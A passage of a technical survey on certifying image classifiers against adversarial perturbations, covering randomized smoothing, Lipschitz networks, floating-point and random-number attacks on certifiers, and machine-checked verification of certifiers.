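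1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute the derivatives of its last hidden layer with respect to the pixels. Use them to approximate the layer by a linear function of the noise.
2. Approximate the distribution of the class scores by a Gaussian with matching mean and covariance. This step also allows for uncertainty in the weights of the final layer.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula, called the Laplace bridge, ignores the correlations between class scores.
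4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class comes first, and use the Clopper-Pearson bound and the two-class formula to get a radius.

The samples in the last step take little compute because they do not require running the network. Certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

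Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that the method preserves formal robustness guarantees. The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for the Dirichlet distribution from which the samples are drawn, but the smoothing theorem needs a bound on $p_A$, the share of real noisy copies that the real network assigns to the class. The procedure does not limit how far the class's share under the Dirichlet distribution can differ from $p_A$.

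The paper does prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian model of the scores when the covariance is small. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most a constant times the size of the covariance, plus smaller terms. This bound does not cover the errors in steps 1 and 2, and the certifier never calculates the constant or subtracts an allowance for the error. Such an allowance could be large. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is $D$, the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Even a divergence of 0.02 would require lowering a bound of 0.9999 to 0.8999, which cuts the radius from $3.7\sigma$ to $1.3\sigma$.

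The linear approximation is the weakest step. It is accurate only for small noise, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 28 even on a small CIFAR-10 image. Consider a network that confidently returns "panda" within distance 1 of an image $x$ and "gibbon" everywhere else. Almost all noisy copies of $x$ lie outside that ball, so $g$ returns "gibbon". The derivatives at $x$ are zero and don't reflect this. If the final layer's weights are well determined, the formula gives a near-unanimous vote for "panda" and a radius of about 1.9. The certificate gives the wrong class for $g$ and is also false for the network itself, whose answer changes at distance 1.

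The published results suggest that this happens with real networks. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a network trained only on clean images, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images correctly at radius 0, while the Laplace-bridged method certified 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. A certificate at radius 0 means only that the class wins more than half of the noisy copies, and with 100,000 copies ordinary smoothing can confirm almost any true majority above 50.5%. So for roughly three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, the formula gave the correct class a majority that it did not have in the actual votes.

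The method is therefore a fast approximation, and its radii are not certificates in the sense used here. It also still draws samples, so it does not remove the failure probability. An analytic formula could soundly replace sampling only if its error had a proven bound and that bound were subtracted before computing the radius.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz network needs neither noise nor samples. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $t$ can never move the list of class scores by more than $Lt$ in $\ell_2$ distance. The gap between two of the scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lt$, because the most efficient way to close a gap is to lower one score and raise the other by the same amount. If $z_A$ is the highest score and $z_B$ the second highest, the prediction is constant for every perturbation shorter than

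$$R = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and scores of 2.0 for "panda" and 1.1 for "gibbon", the radius is $0.9/1.414 = 0.64$, about the same as in the smoothing example. One run of the network gives both the class and the certificate.

Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound, which holds for any base classifier, but it can only estimate the vote by sampling. A Lipschitz network computes its scores exactly, but its designer has to restrict the network so that the scores change slowly as the input changes.

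For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is too large to be a useful $L$. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so it has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any sequence of such layers.

Orthogonal matrices are hard to train because an ordinary training step adds a correction to the matrix, and the result is no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs restored orthogonality with heavy computation at every step. Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt network is the largest of this kind so far, instead multiply the matrix by a close approximation of a small rotation, computed from the first few terms of a series. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. This made it possible to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, while most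 earlier ones had at most 32 million.

The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Ordinary networks do this with convolutions, small filters that compute weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel, with the image edges wrapped round, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its features by one position in the four directions and uses the orthogonal matrices to do the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

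An ordinary network first learns to detect edges by amplifying small differences between neighbouring pixels, but a distance-preserving network cannot amplify anything. By the theorem, it must also separate the top two scores by 1.41 to certify a radius of 1 with $L = 1$, so two images of different classes less than 2 apart cannot both receive a correct certificate of that radius.

### Accuracy and cost compared

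Both approaches have improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, taking 110 seconds per image. The best benchmark for comparing them now is ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0.

The smoothing results in the table come from Lin and colleagues, who ran existing methods as baselines with $\sigma = 0.5$ and networks trained on noisy images. These figures are second-hand, but the problems with Lin and colleagues' own method do not affect them. The results for Lipschitz networks come from Hu and colleagues. LiResNet is an earlier design by some of the same researchers.

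| Method | Guarantee | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Cost per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, one network | Probabilistic | 56.5% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
| Smoothing, betting sequence | Probabilistic | 56.4% | 34.2% | 24.9 s |
| Smoothing, ensemble | Probabilistic | 61.2% | 39.6% | 120.3 s |
| LiResNet | Deterministic | 18.8% | 14.2% | One network run |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | Deterministic | 40.2% | 21.1% | One network run |
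| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% | One network run |

For smoothing, "ordinary accuracy" is certified accuracy at radius 0, which counts abstentions as errors. The ensemble runs several networks on every noisy copy, so its short time is surprising and may reflect early stopping.

At this radius, the largest LipNeXt network certifies 12 percentage points fewer images than a single smoothed network and 17 fewer than the ensemble. Its ordinary accuracy is also 15 points below the single smoothed network's. ACES independently reports a smoothed model that certified 42.2% of images at the same radius and noise level, which would make the certification gap about 20 points.

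The gap is at least as large at small radii. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Jeong and Shin's smoothed classifier, which uses noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ and removes it with a diffusion model, certified 61.4% at a radius of 0.5. A certificate for 0.5 also covers 0.14, so the smoothed classifier leads by at least 20 points at the smaller radius, and its certified accuracy exceeds LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy.

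Deterministic certificates need far less computation than those from smoothing. A run of a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters takes more computation than a run of the networks used for smoothing. But even if it took a hundred times as much, a LipNeXt certificate would need only a thousandth of the computation of one based on 100,000 noisy copies. The betting method reduces the computation needed for smoothing about fivefold, which still leaves a large gap. Ordinary predictions also take less computation with a deterministic network, since a smoothed classifier needs hundreds or thousands of runs to answer a query reliably.

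On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are much closer. LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 59.2% of images at radius 0.28, and therefore at least that many at radius 0.25, with an ordinary accuracy of 81.5%. At radius 0.25, the baselines of Lin and colleagues certify 51.8% with one smoothed network and 60.1% with an ensemble. Their noise level of 0.5 is higher than ideal for such a small radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 61% at the same radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 77%.

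With 512 million parameters and extra training images generated by a diffusion model, LipNeXt reaches 68.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.28 and 92.7% ordinary accuracy. On small images and at small radii, then, a deterministic certificate no longer requires an obvious sacrifice of accuracy. This does not establish that Lipschitz networks are ahead on CIFAR-10, because none of these smoothing results had comparable advantages.

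Larger networks may narrow the gap on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while adding layers beyond 64 did not help. But on all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 1.3 percentage points. If every further doubling added the same amount, it would take more than nine to match the single smoothed network in the table. Closing the gap therefore probably requires better designs or more training data as well as larger networks.

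## Floating-point arithmetic and random number generators

The proofs for deterministic and probabilistic certificates use exact real numbers, but the programs that compute the certificates use rounded ones. For smoothing, the failure probability $\alpha$ accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample. The proof also assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian, that the draws are independent, and that the program estimates the probability the theorem needs. If any of these assumptions fails, a smaller $\alpha$ or a larger sample does not help, because the program just estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

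Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a valid certificate also requires that the base classifier's output on one noisy copy not depend on the copies it has already seen. A program that returned "panda" for its first million runs and "gibbon" afterwards could get a unanimous vote and a false certificate.

### How rounding leaves a trace

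Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are wider for large numbers than for small ones. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent.

The rounded sum of a value and noise can reveal something about the original value. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with an 8-bit toy format whose numbers are 0.25 apart near 4.5 and 0.125 apart near 2. Adding $-4.5$ to 6.5 gives 2, and adding $-4.25$ gives 2.25. The format has no number between $-4.5$ and $-4.25$, so no noise value can turn 6.5 into 2.125, even though the format includes 2.125. A result of 2.125 therefore rules out 6.5 as the original value.

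A short test detects this trace in the formats that neural networks use. To check whether a noisy value $x$ could have come from an original value $a$, subtract $a$, add it back, and see whether the result is still $x$:

$$(x \ominus a) \oplus a = x.$$

The circles mark operations with rounding. The equation always holds in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, it holds for almost every $x$ produced by adding noise to $a$ but fails for many other values of $x$.

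Voráček and Hein use this test as a base classifier for a single pixel value, with $a = 210/255$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The classifier returns class 1 if the equation holds and class 0 otherwise. At the pixel value 210/255, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies pass the test, which gives a certified radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound and 1.9 with the Clopper-Pearson bound. The pixel value 0 is 0.82 away, inside both radii, but only 46% of its noisy copies pass. The smoothed prediction there is class 0, so both certificates are false.

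The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, and rounding can destroy this overlap. Voráček and Hein found that, with $\sigma = 1$, every pixel value of at least five brightness levels has another value at most two levels away that could have produced fewer than 99% of the same noisy copies. The effect is small for one pixel value, but it compounds across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If half of them are changed to such nearby values, at most $0.99^{1536}$ of the original image's noisy copies, or about 2 in 10 million, could also have come from the changed image. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies would probably contain none of these.

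### False certificates for CIFAR-10

The same test works on whole images if the base classifier requires every pixel value to pass. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 copies, CERTIFY then gives the original image a radius of 3.81, the largest possible. Voráček and Hein altered every image in the CIFAR-10 test set by raising 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness level. This moves an image by less than 0.09, but at most 20% of the noisy copies still passed.

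They then built a classifier that appears perfectly robust. It divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and stores 500 test images from each. If a noisy copy carries the rounding trace of a stored image, the classifier returns that image's group. Otherwise, it chooses a group based only on whether the first pixel value is bright or dark.

On the 1,000 stored images, this classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, yet each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attack removes the trace by darkening almost every value by one level. With the trace gone, the first value decides the vote, and the attack changes it by 240 levels. The total change has length 0.97. Some of the resulting inputs are not valid images, because a black pixel cannot get darker, but the certificate still covers them because it applies to every point within its radius.

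The 100% figure is partly an extrapolation. Voráček and Hein ran only 100 noisy copies per image, because 100,000 would have taken about a day on a machine with 64 cores. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies supports a radius of only 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.001$. To claim a radius of 3, they assume that at least 99,900 of 100,000 copies would carry the trace. This is plausible, because Reiser and Knuth showed in 1975 that numbers formed by adding $a$ almost always pass the test.

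A dishonest company could use this classifier for inputs near a known test set and an ordinary network for all others. An inspector who ran the standard certifier on that test set would find excellent robustness. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them.

### A repair for images

One possible repair is to round each noisy image to a coarser grid before running the network. This removes most of the trace, but a rounding error can still push a value across the boundary between two grid points. Voráček and Hein estimate that about 14% of noisy ImageNet copies contain a value close enough to a boundary for this to happen. The software that generates Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors.

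Their repair avoids floating-point noise altogether. It works for images whose pixel values are whole brightness levels from 0 to 255:

1. Place a rounding step in front of the network, so that the base classifier first rounds the noisy image to whole levels and then classifies it. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including this one.
2. Compute the probability that the noise moves a pixel value by each whole number of levels. This is the area of the bell curve over an interval one level wide. With $\sigma = 0.5$, or 127.5 levels, a value stays where it is with probability 0.31%.
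3. Divide the integers from 0 to $2^{64}-1$ into consecutive blocks with sizes proportional to these probabilities. Software that computes with as many digits as necessary can place the boundaries correctly.
4. For each pixel value, draw a random 64-bit integer, find its block, and move the value by the corresponding number of levels. Values that go beyond fixed outer limits stay at the limit.
5. If an integer falls exactly on a boundary, count that noisy copy as a vote against the class. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that this happens even once is below 4 in a million.
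6. Run the network on the copies, count the votes, and compute the radius as in CERTIFY.

The same blocks work for every starting value, because moving the centre of the bell curve by a whole number of levels moves all the probabilities by the same number. The program therefore draws the rounded noisy image directly and needs only fair coin tosses, 64 for each pixel value. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, below the distance of 0.82 to the changed prediction.

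Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem applies to whatever function the network computes in rounded arithmetic. The radius calculation still needs care, because standard functions for $\Phi^{-1}$ and the Clopper-Pearson bound also round.

For ordinary networks, the repair hardly changes the results. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for a 110-layer network trained by other researchers.

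| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, σ = 0.5 | 70.6% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% |
| Repaired, σ = 0.5 | 70.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% |
| Standard, σ = 1.0 | 51.6% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| Repaired, σ = 1.0 | 51.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 18.2% |

Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference for any of the networks they tested, including several for ImageNet. This suggests that ordinary training does not produce classifiers that exploit rounding, but they note that failing to find a counterexample proves nothing about other networks.

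They describe the additional computing time as negligible, but this depends on using the same noise for every image. With shared noise, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds, and the time for an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies rose from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise is safe for a fixed test set, but a public service has to draw fresh noise after it receives each input. Faster sampling code could reduce the extra time.

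Inputs that are not whole levels need an extra step. The certifier can round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded point, and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. For a CIFAR-10 image and a grid spacing of 0.001, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is twice the correct value.)

### Tampered random numbers

Even the repaired method needs fair coin tosses. Software usually gets them from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish its output from true random numbers noticeably better than chance. Many machine learning libraries instead use generators designed for speed. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of PyTorch's default generator, Philox, whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster.

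In one threat model, the attacker can change only the random number generator. The user has a model that has not been tampered with and correct smoothing code, but gets random numbers from a library, cloud provider or chip that the attacker has compromised. The attacker may want to overstate the certified radius, so that the user trusts a fragile prediction, or understate it, so that the user wastes computation or rejects a sound prediction. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness and a widely used encryption library adopted it as its default.

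A linear classifier shows how biased noise affects the radius. Suppose the decision boundary is 0.5 away from the input and the user believes $\sigma = 0.5$. With correct noise, the winning class gets $\Phi(1) = 84\%$ of the votes, and the formula returns the true distance of 0.5. If the generator actually produces noise half as large, the share rises to $\Phi(2) = 98\%$ and the formula returns 1.0, and taking more samples only brings the result closer to this wrong value.

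Dahiya and colleagues tampered with the default generator of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to make its noise lopsided, more concentrated near zero, or less concentrated near zero, each to varying degrees. The strongest lopsided version never produced a negative value. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 noisy copies each, then compared the radii with those from the original generator. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of the two most effective changes. The percentages refer to images that received the same class with both generators.

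| Noise | Largest overstatement | Images overstated by more than 1.5 times | Normality test, 5,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, strong | 81 times | 28% | Detected |
| Lopsided, mild | 18 times | 9% | Detected |
| Concentrated, strong | 41 times | 26% | Detected |
| Concentrated, mild | 6 times | 7% | Missed |

The factor of 81 makes the attack look stronger than it is. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.80, so the original radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The share of images whose radius is greatly overstated is more informative.

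An overstated radius may also still be correct, because the original radius was only a lower limit. Dahiya and colleagues measured radii and accuracy but did not search for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii. They rely on earlier attacks by Cohen and colleagues on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, which succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

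The standard checks missed some of the tampering. Dahiya and colleagues applied the 15 statistical tests for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards institute. On streams of a million bits, three of the tests detected every version of the attack. On streams of up to about 100,000 bits, the same three largely missed the two mild versions, although NIST recommends a minimum length of only 100 bits for these tests. A separate test of whether the noise is Gaussian detected the mild lopsided version but missed the mild concentrated one. The version that produced the 81-fold overstatement was easy to detect, while the one that was hardest to detect overstated radii by at most six times.

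Longer tests would help, but the full NIST suite takes hours, so users cannot run it continuously. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself, using several tests and about 100,000 values, and checking the generator's design and code. The fix for rounding errors does not stop this attack, because biased integers would still produce biased noise.

### Counting the wrong votes

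A certifier with good random numbers can still calculate the wrong statistic. Khilji and colleagues found such an error in the published image code of *AuditVotes* (2025), which tries to improve smoothing by discarding the network's low-confidence votes. A class's share of the retained votes can overstate its share of all noisy copies (see the section on the smoothing theorem).

According to the audit, the error arises because the code drops every noisy copy for which the network's highest class score is 0.9 or lower, then computes the binomial bound from the number of copies retained instead of the number drawn. The code puts this bound into the usual radius formula, although the bound is valid only for the predicted class's share of the retained copies.

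Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 copies remain, that 4,900 of these are votes for "panda" and 100 for "gibbon", and that $\sigma = 0.25$. Ignoring sampling error, the code uses a share of 98% and computes a radius of 0.51. The correct shares are 49% and 1%, which give a radius of 0.29 under the general formula.

The error is in the *AuditVotes* paper as well as the code. The paper claims to prove the same radius for any filter, so checking the code against it would not have revealed the problem. The audit covers only the method's extension to images with Gaussian noise, not its main certificate for graph classifiers.

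Khilji and colleagues ran the published network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On average, the filter retained 49% of the noisy copies. At radius 0.5, the published calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, but using the correct shares reduced this to 32.0%. The same network without any filter certified 39.2%, so the filter lowered certified accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of raising it by 21, as it had appeared to. The correction needs no additional runs of the network.

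They chose 128 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, without looking at the network's output, and attacked them to check whether any certificates were false. For 12 images, they found a perturbation shorter than the stated radius that changed the filtered classifier's prediction. They confirmed each case with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of both the original and the altered image, keeping the chance of any error across all the tests to at most 0.001. Because they tried only one attack on a small set of images, we cannot infer from this result how common false certificates are overall.

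### Rounding errors in deterministic verifiers

Rounding can also invalidate deterministic certificates, which do not need random numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a program meant to determine exactly whether a network has an adversarial example within a given $\ell_\infty$ distance. They tested networks that they had adversarially trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

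Jia and Rinard's attack begins by darkening a photograph until MIPVerify only just certifies it. The attack then uses the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to changing its answer. Tiny random changes to this image alter the rounding errors inside the network, and some of them change the predicted class. This produces an adversarial example that MIPVerify's certificate rules out. PyTorch can perform the same network calculation in several ways, each with different rounding errors, so the attack needs separate adversarial images for each. When the attacker could also design the network, Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from CROWN, a conservative verifier.

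Rounding can invalidate even the simple certificate for a linear classifier, $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples within the computed radius in more than half of their attempts on random linear classifiers. On MNIST, they succeeded in up to 23% of attempts on a trained linear classifier and up to 15% on a neural network. These figures count an attack as successful if the perturbation's length, as computed by standard software, is no greater than the radius. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the true length instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

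Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the number of input values and calculations. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which tracks lower and upper limits for every intermediate result, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. If the numerator of the linear formula lies between 0.899 and 0.901 and the denominator between 1.999 and 2.001, the safe radius is $0.899/2.001$, or about 0.449, instead of 0.450.

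Some verifiers already use such bounds. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors to be very small in networks with a small Lipschitz constant, because these networks do not amplify errors from one layer to the next. *LipNeXt* is a network of this kind. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors in certificates based on a Lipschitz constant.

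Interval arithmetic alone does not guarantee that a certificate holds for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that interval arithmetic bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. The rounded result also depends on the order of operations. In the 8-bit format above, adding 2.375, 3.75 and 3.25 from left to right gives 9, but adding the last two first gives 9.5. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the calculations, and these networks misled every verifier the paper tested.

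A verifier could cover every possible order and precision, but Szász and colleagues argue that this requires much more computation. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks that calculate with integers, which avoids floating-point errors. The repaired form of smoothing has the advantage of certifying the network as it actually runs. But if the service moves the network to hardware that rounds differently, the base classifier may change, and the old certificate would then no longer apply.

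## What can be machine-checked about each kind of ensemble

A machine-checked proof can rule out many of the programming errors described in the previous section, but it relies on assumptions. Such a proof has four parts. The specification states exactly what the program must do, and the program is the code that people will run. The checker is software that accepts a proof only if every step is justified. The trusted assumptions are everything the proof uses without proving, such as mathematical axioms, the compiler and the hardware.

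The checker is often a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL, which *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes as a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A proof with an unjustified step does not compile. If a mathematician leaves a hypothesis unproved, it must appear in the theorem's statement, where every reader can see it. Lean's largest library of mathematics, Mathlib, relies on only three axioms.

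### The two specifications

In the voting rule, model $i$ returns a class $c_i(x)$, and $s_i(x) = 1$ means that its certifier certifies that class within radius $R$. The proof assumes that every constituent model is sound:

$$s_i(x) = 1 \;\wedge\; \|x'-x\| \le R \;\Rightarrow\; c_i(x') = c_i(x) \quad \text{for all } i, x, x'.$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". Let $F(x)$ be the ensemble's class, and let $S(x) = 1$ mean that the ensemble certifies it. The specification is the same statement about the ensemble:

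$$S(x) = 1 \;\wedge\; \|x'-x\| \le R \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

In a proof assistant, the earlier counting argument reduces to two facts about finite sets. Let $A = F(x)$, and let $B$ be any other class. The models with a certificate for $A$ at $x$ are a subset of those that vote for $A$ at $x'$. The models that vote for $B$ at $x'$ are a subset of those that have a certificate for $B$ at $x$ or no certificate. Comparing the sizes of these sets completes the proof. Distance appears only in the assumption about the constituent models, so the proof needs no facts about networks or geometry.

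For a fixed number of models and classes, a computer can try every case. With five models and three classes, each model has six possible outputs at $x$ and three possible classes at $x'$, which makes $6^5 \times 3^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$ combinations. A program can discard the combinations that contradict a certificate and confirm that no certified prediction changes in the rest. For a cascade of two models and two classes, a similar search would find the counterexample among 256 combinations.

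The specification of CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, has a different form. For every base classifier $f$ and input $x$,

$$\Pr_\omega\big[\,\text{CERTIFY}(f,x;\omega) = (c,R) \;\wedge\; g(x+\delta) \ne c \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_2 < R\,\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $\omega$ stands for all the noise values drawn in one run. This limits how often false certificates occur across runs, whereas the voting specification applies to every single output. One false certificate from a verified voting ensemble would prove that some assumption is wrong. One from a verified CERTIFY could just be bad luck, so a tester would need enough of them to show that their rate exceeds $\alpha$.

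The quantifier "for every base classifier $f$ and input $x$" is outside the probability because $f$ and $x$ must be fixed before the draw, as stated earlier.

A program that never issues a certificate satisfies both specifications. Users therefore also have to measure how many inputs a verified program certifies.

### A verified certifier for one network

The voting proof assumes that the constituent models are sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) proves this for one class of networks, and the proof covers the certifier's actual code. The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after each routine runs, and Dafny checks that the code meets these conditions for every possible input.

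The certifier works in two stages. Before deployment, it computes a number $L_{ij}$ for every pair of classes, which bounds how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input moves. Then, for each output of the network, it certifies the leading class $j$ within distance $\epsilon$ if

$$z_j - z_i > \epsilon L_{ij} \quad \text{for every other class } i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. Suppose "panda" leads "gibbon" by 0.9 and their bound is 2. A perturbation of length 0.3 can change the gap by at most 0.6, so "gibbon" cannot overtake "panda". This check takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network.

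Computing the bounds takes much longer. The networks multiply by a matrix in each layer and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and never increases distances. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $L_{ij}$ is the product of the operator norms of all the matrices except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between rows $i$ and $j$ of the last matrix.

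The power method, the usual way to estimate an operator norm, approaches the true value from below, so its estimate can be too small, which can lead to false certificates. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, squaring the operator norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm, and takes one more square root per replacement to undo the squaring. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the true value is 2. The bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two.

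Dafny verified that if the certifier approves an output, no perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$ can change the predicted class. This holds in every run and involves no probability. The proof takes some standard mathematics as axioms, including the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms. Users also have to trust Dafny and its compiler.

The certifier calculates with fractions of unlimited precision and rounds only where it can bound the error. However, the specification also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the proof does not cover the floating-point arithmetic of the deployed network. The proof also applies only to fully connected networks with ReLU units and no bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer.

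The table shows the results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Distance ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Verification itself barely reduces accuracy. On the same networks, an unverified certifier by Leino and co-authors gave accuracy figures at most 0.22 percentage points higher. The restriction to simple networks reduces accuracy much more. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified result of 78.1% for more advanced CIFAR-10 networks at the same distance.

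Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the unverified certifier on which they modeled their own. One came from a constant of $10^{-9}$ that the code added to avoid dividing by zero, which made the Lipschitz bounds too low for layers with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. The unverified certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images.

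One of the other two flaws was a rounding error that could produce a Lipschitz bound of zero. The other was a mistake in the final check that made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any distance. Dafny's proof rules out all three flaws in the new certifier.

Dafny verified the same property that the voting rule requires of its constituent models. A voting ensemble of these networks could therefore have a machine-checked proof that runs from the weight matrices to the final vote.

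### Checking the rules or checking each answer

Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Verifying the large libraries that implement most certifiers is therefore impractical, but there are options that take less effort.

One approach is to check a certifier's mathematical rules instead of its code. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, built a tool called ProveSound that does this for certifiers that bound the values each neuron can take. The user writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow. ProveSound uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for a case in which a neuron's true value lies outside its computed bounds. If the solver proves there is no such case, the rule is sound.

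Suppose the input $x$ of a ReLU unit lies between $-1$ and 3. DeepPoly, a widely used certifier, bounds the output from above by the line $\frac34(x+1)$, which is valid over the whole range. If a designer forgot the constant and wrote $\frac34 x$, the solver could return the counterexample $x = 3$, where the output is 3 but the bound is only 2.25.

A rule has to be sound for every network, but a solver cannot check infinitely many of them. ProveSound therefore analyses a symbolic network with unknown weights and values, which represents any part of a network to which the rule could apply. Singh and colleagues prove that this check is enough to show that the rule is sound for every network. Their results cover networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each. A correct rule can still lead to false certificates if the library that implements it has a bug.

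Another option is to check each answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how this works for Marabou, a neural network verifier that outputs a proof with each answer. The proof uses the Farkas lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, adding $x \ge 2$ and $-x \ge -1$ gives $0 \ge 1$. The weights are the proof, and checking them takes only simple arithmetic. The original checker was an unverified C++ program. Other researchers later wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct.

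A smoothing certificate has no comparable short proof. A checker could rerun the network on the recorded noisy copies and confirm the vote count, but the certificate can still be wrong if the sample was unlucky. Komendantskaya notes that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees also lack checkable proofs, and that producing such proofs will require formal libraries of probability theory.

### The parts of a verified smoothing certifier

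No one appears to have published a machine-verified implementation of CERTIFY. It would need five parts:

1. a formal proof of the smoothing theorem, including the Neyman-Pearson step or the equivalent Lipschitz argument;
2. a formal proof that the binomial lower bound fails with probability at most $\alpha$;
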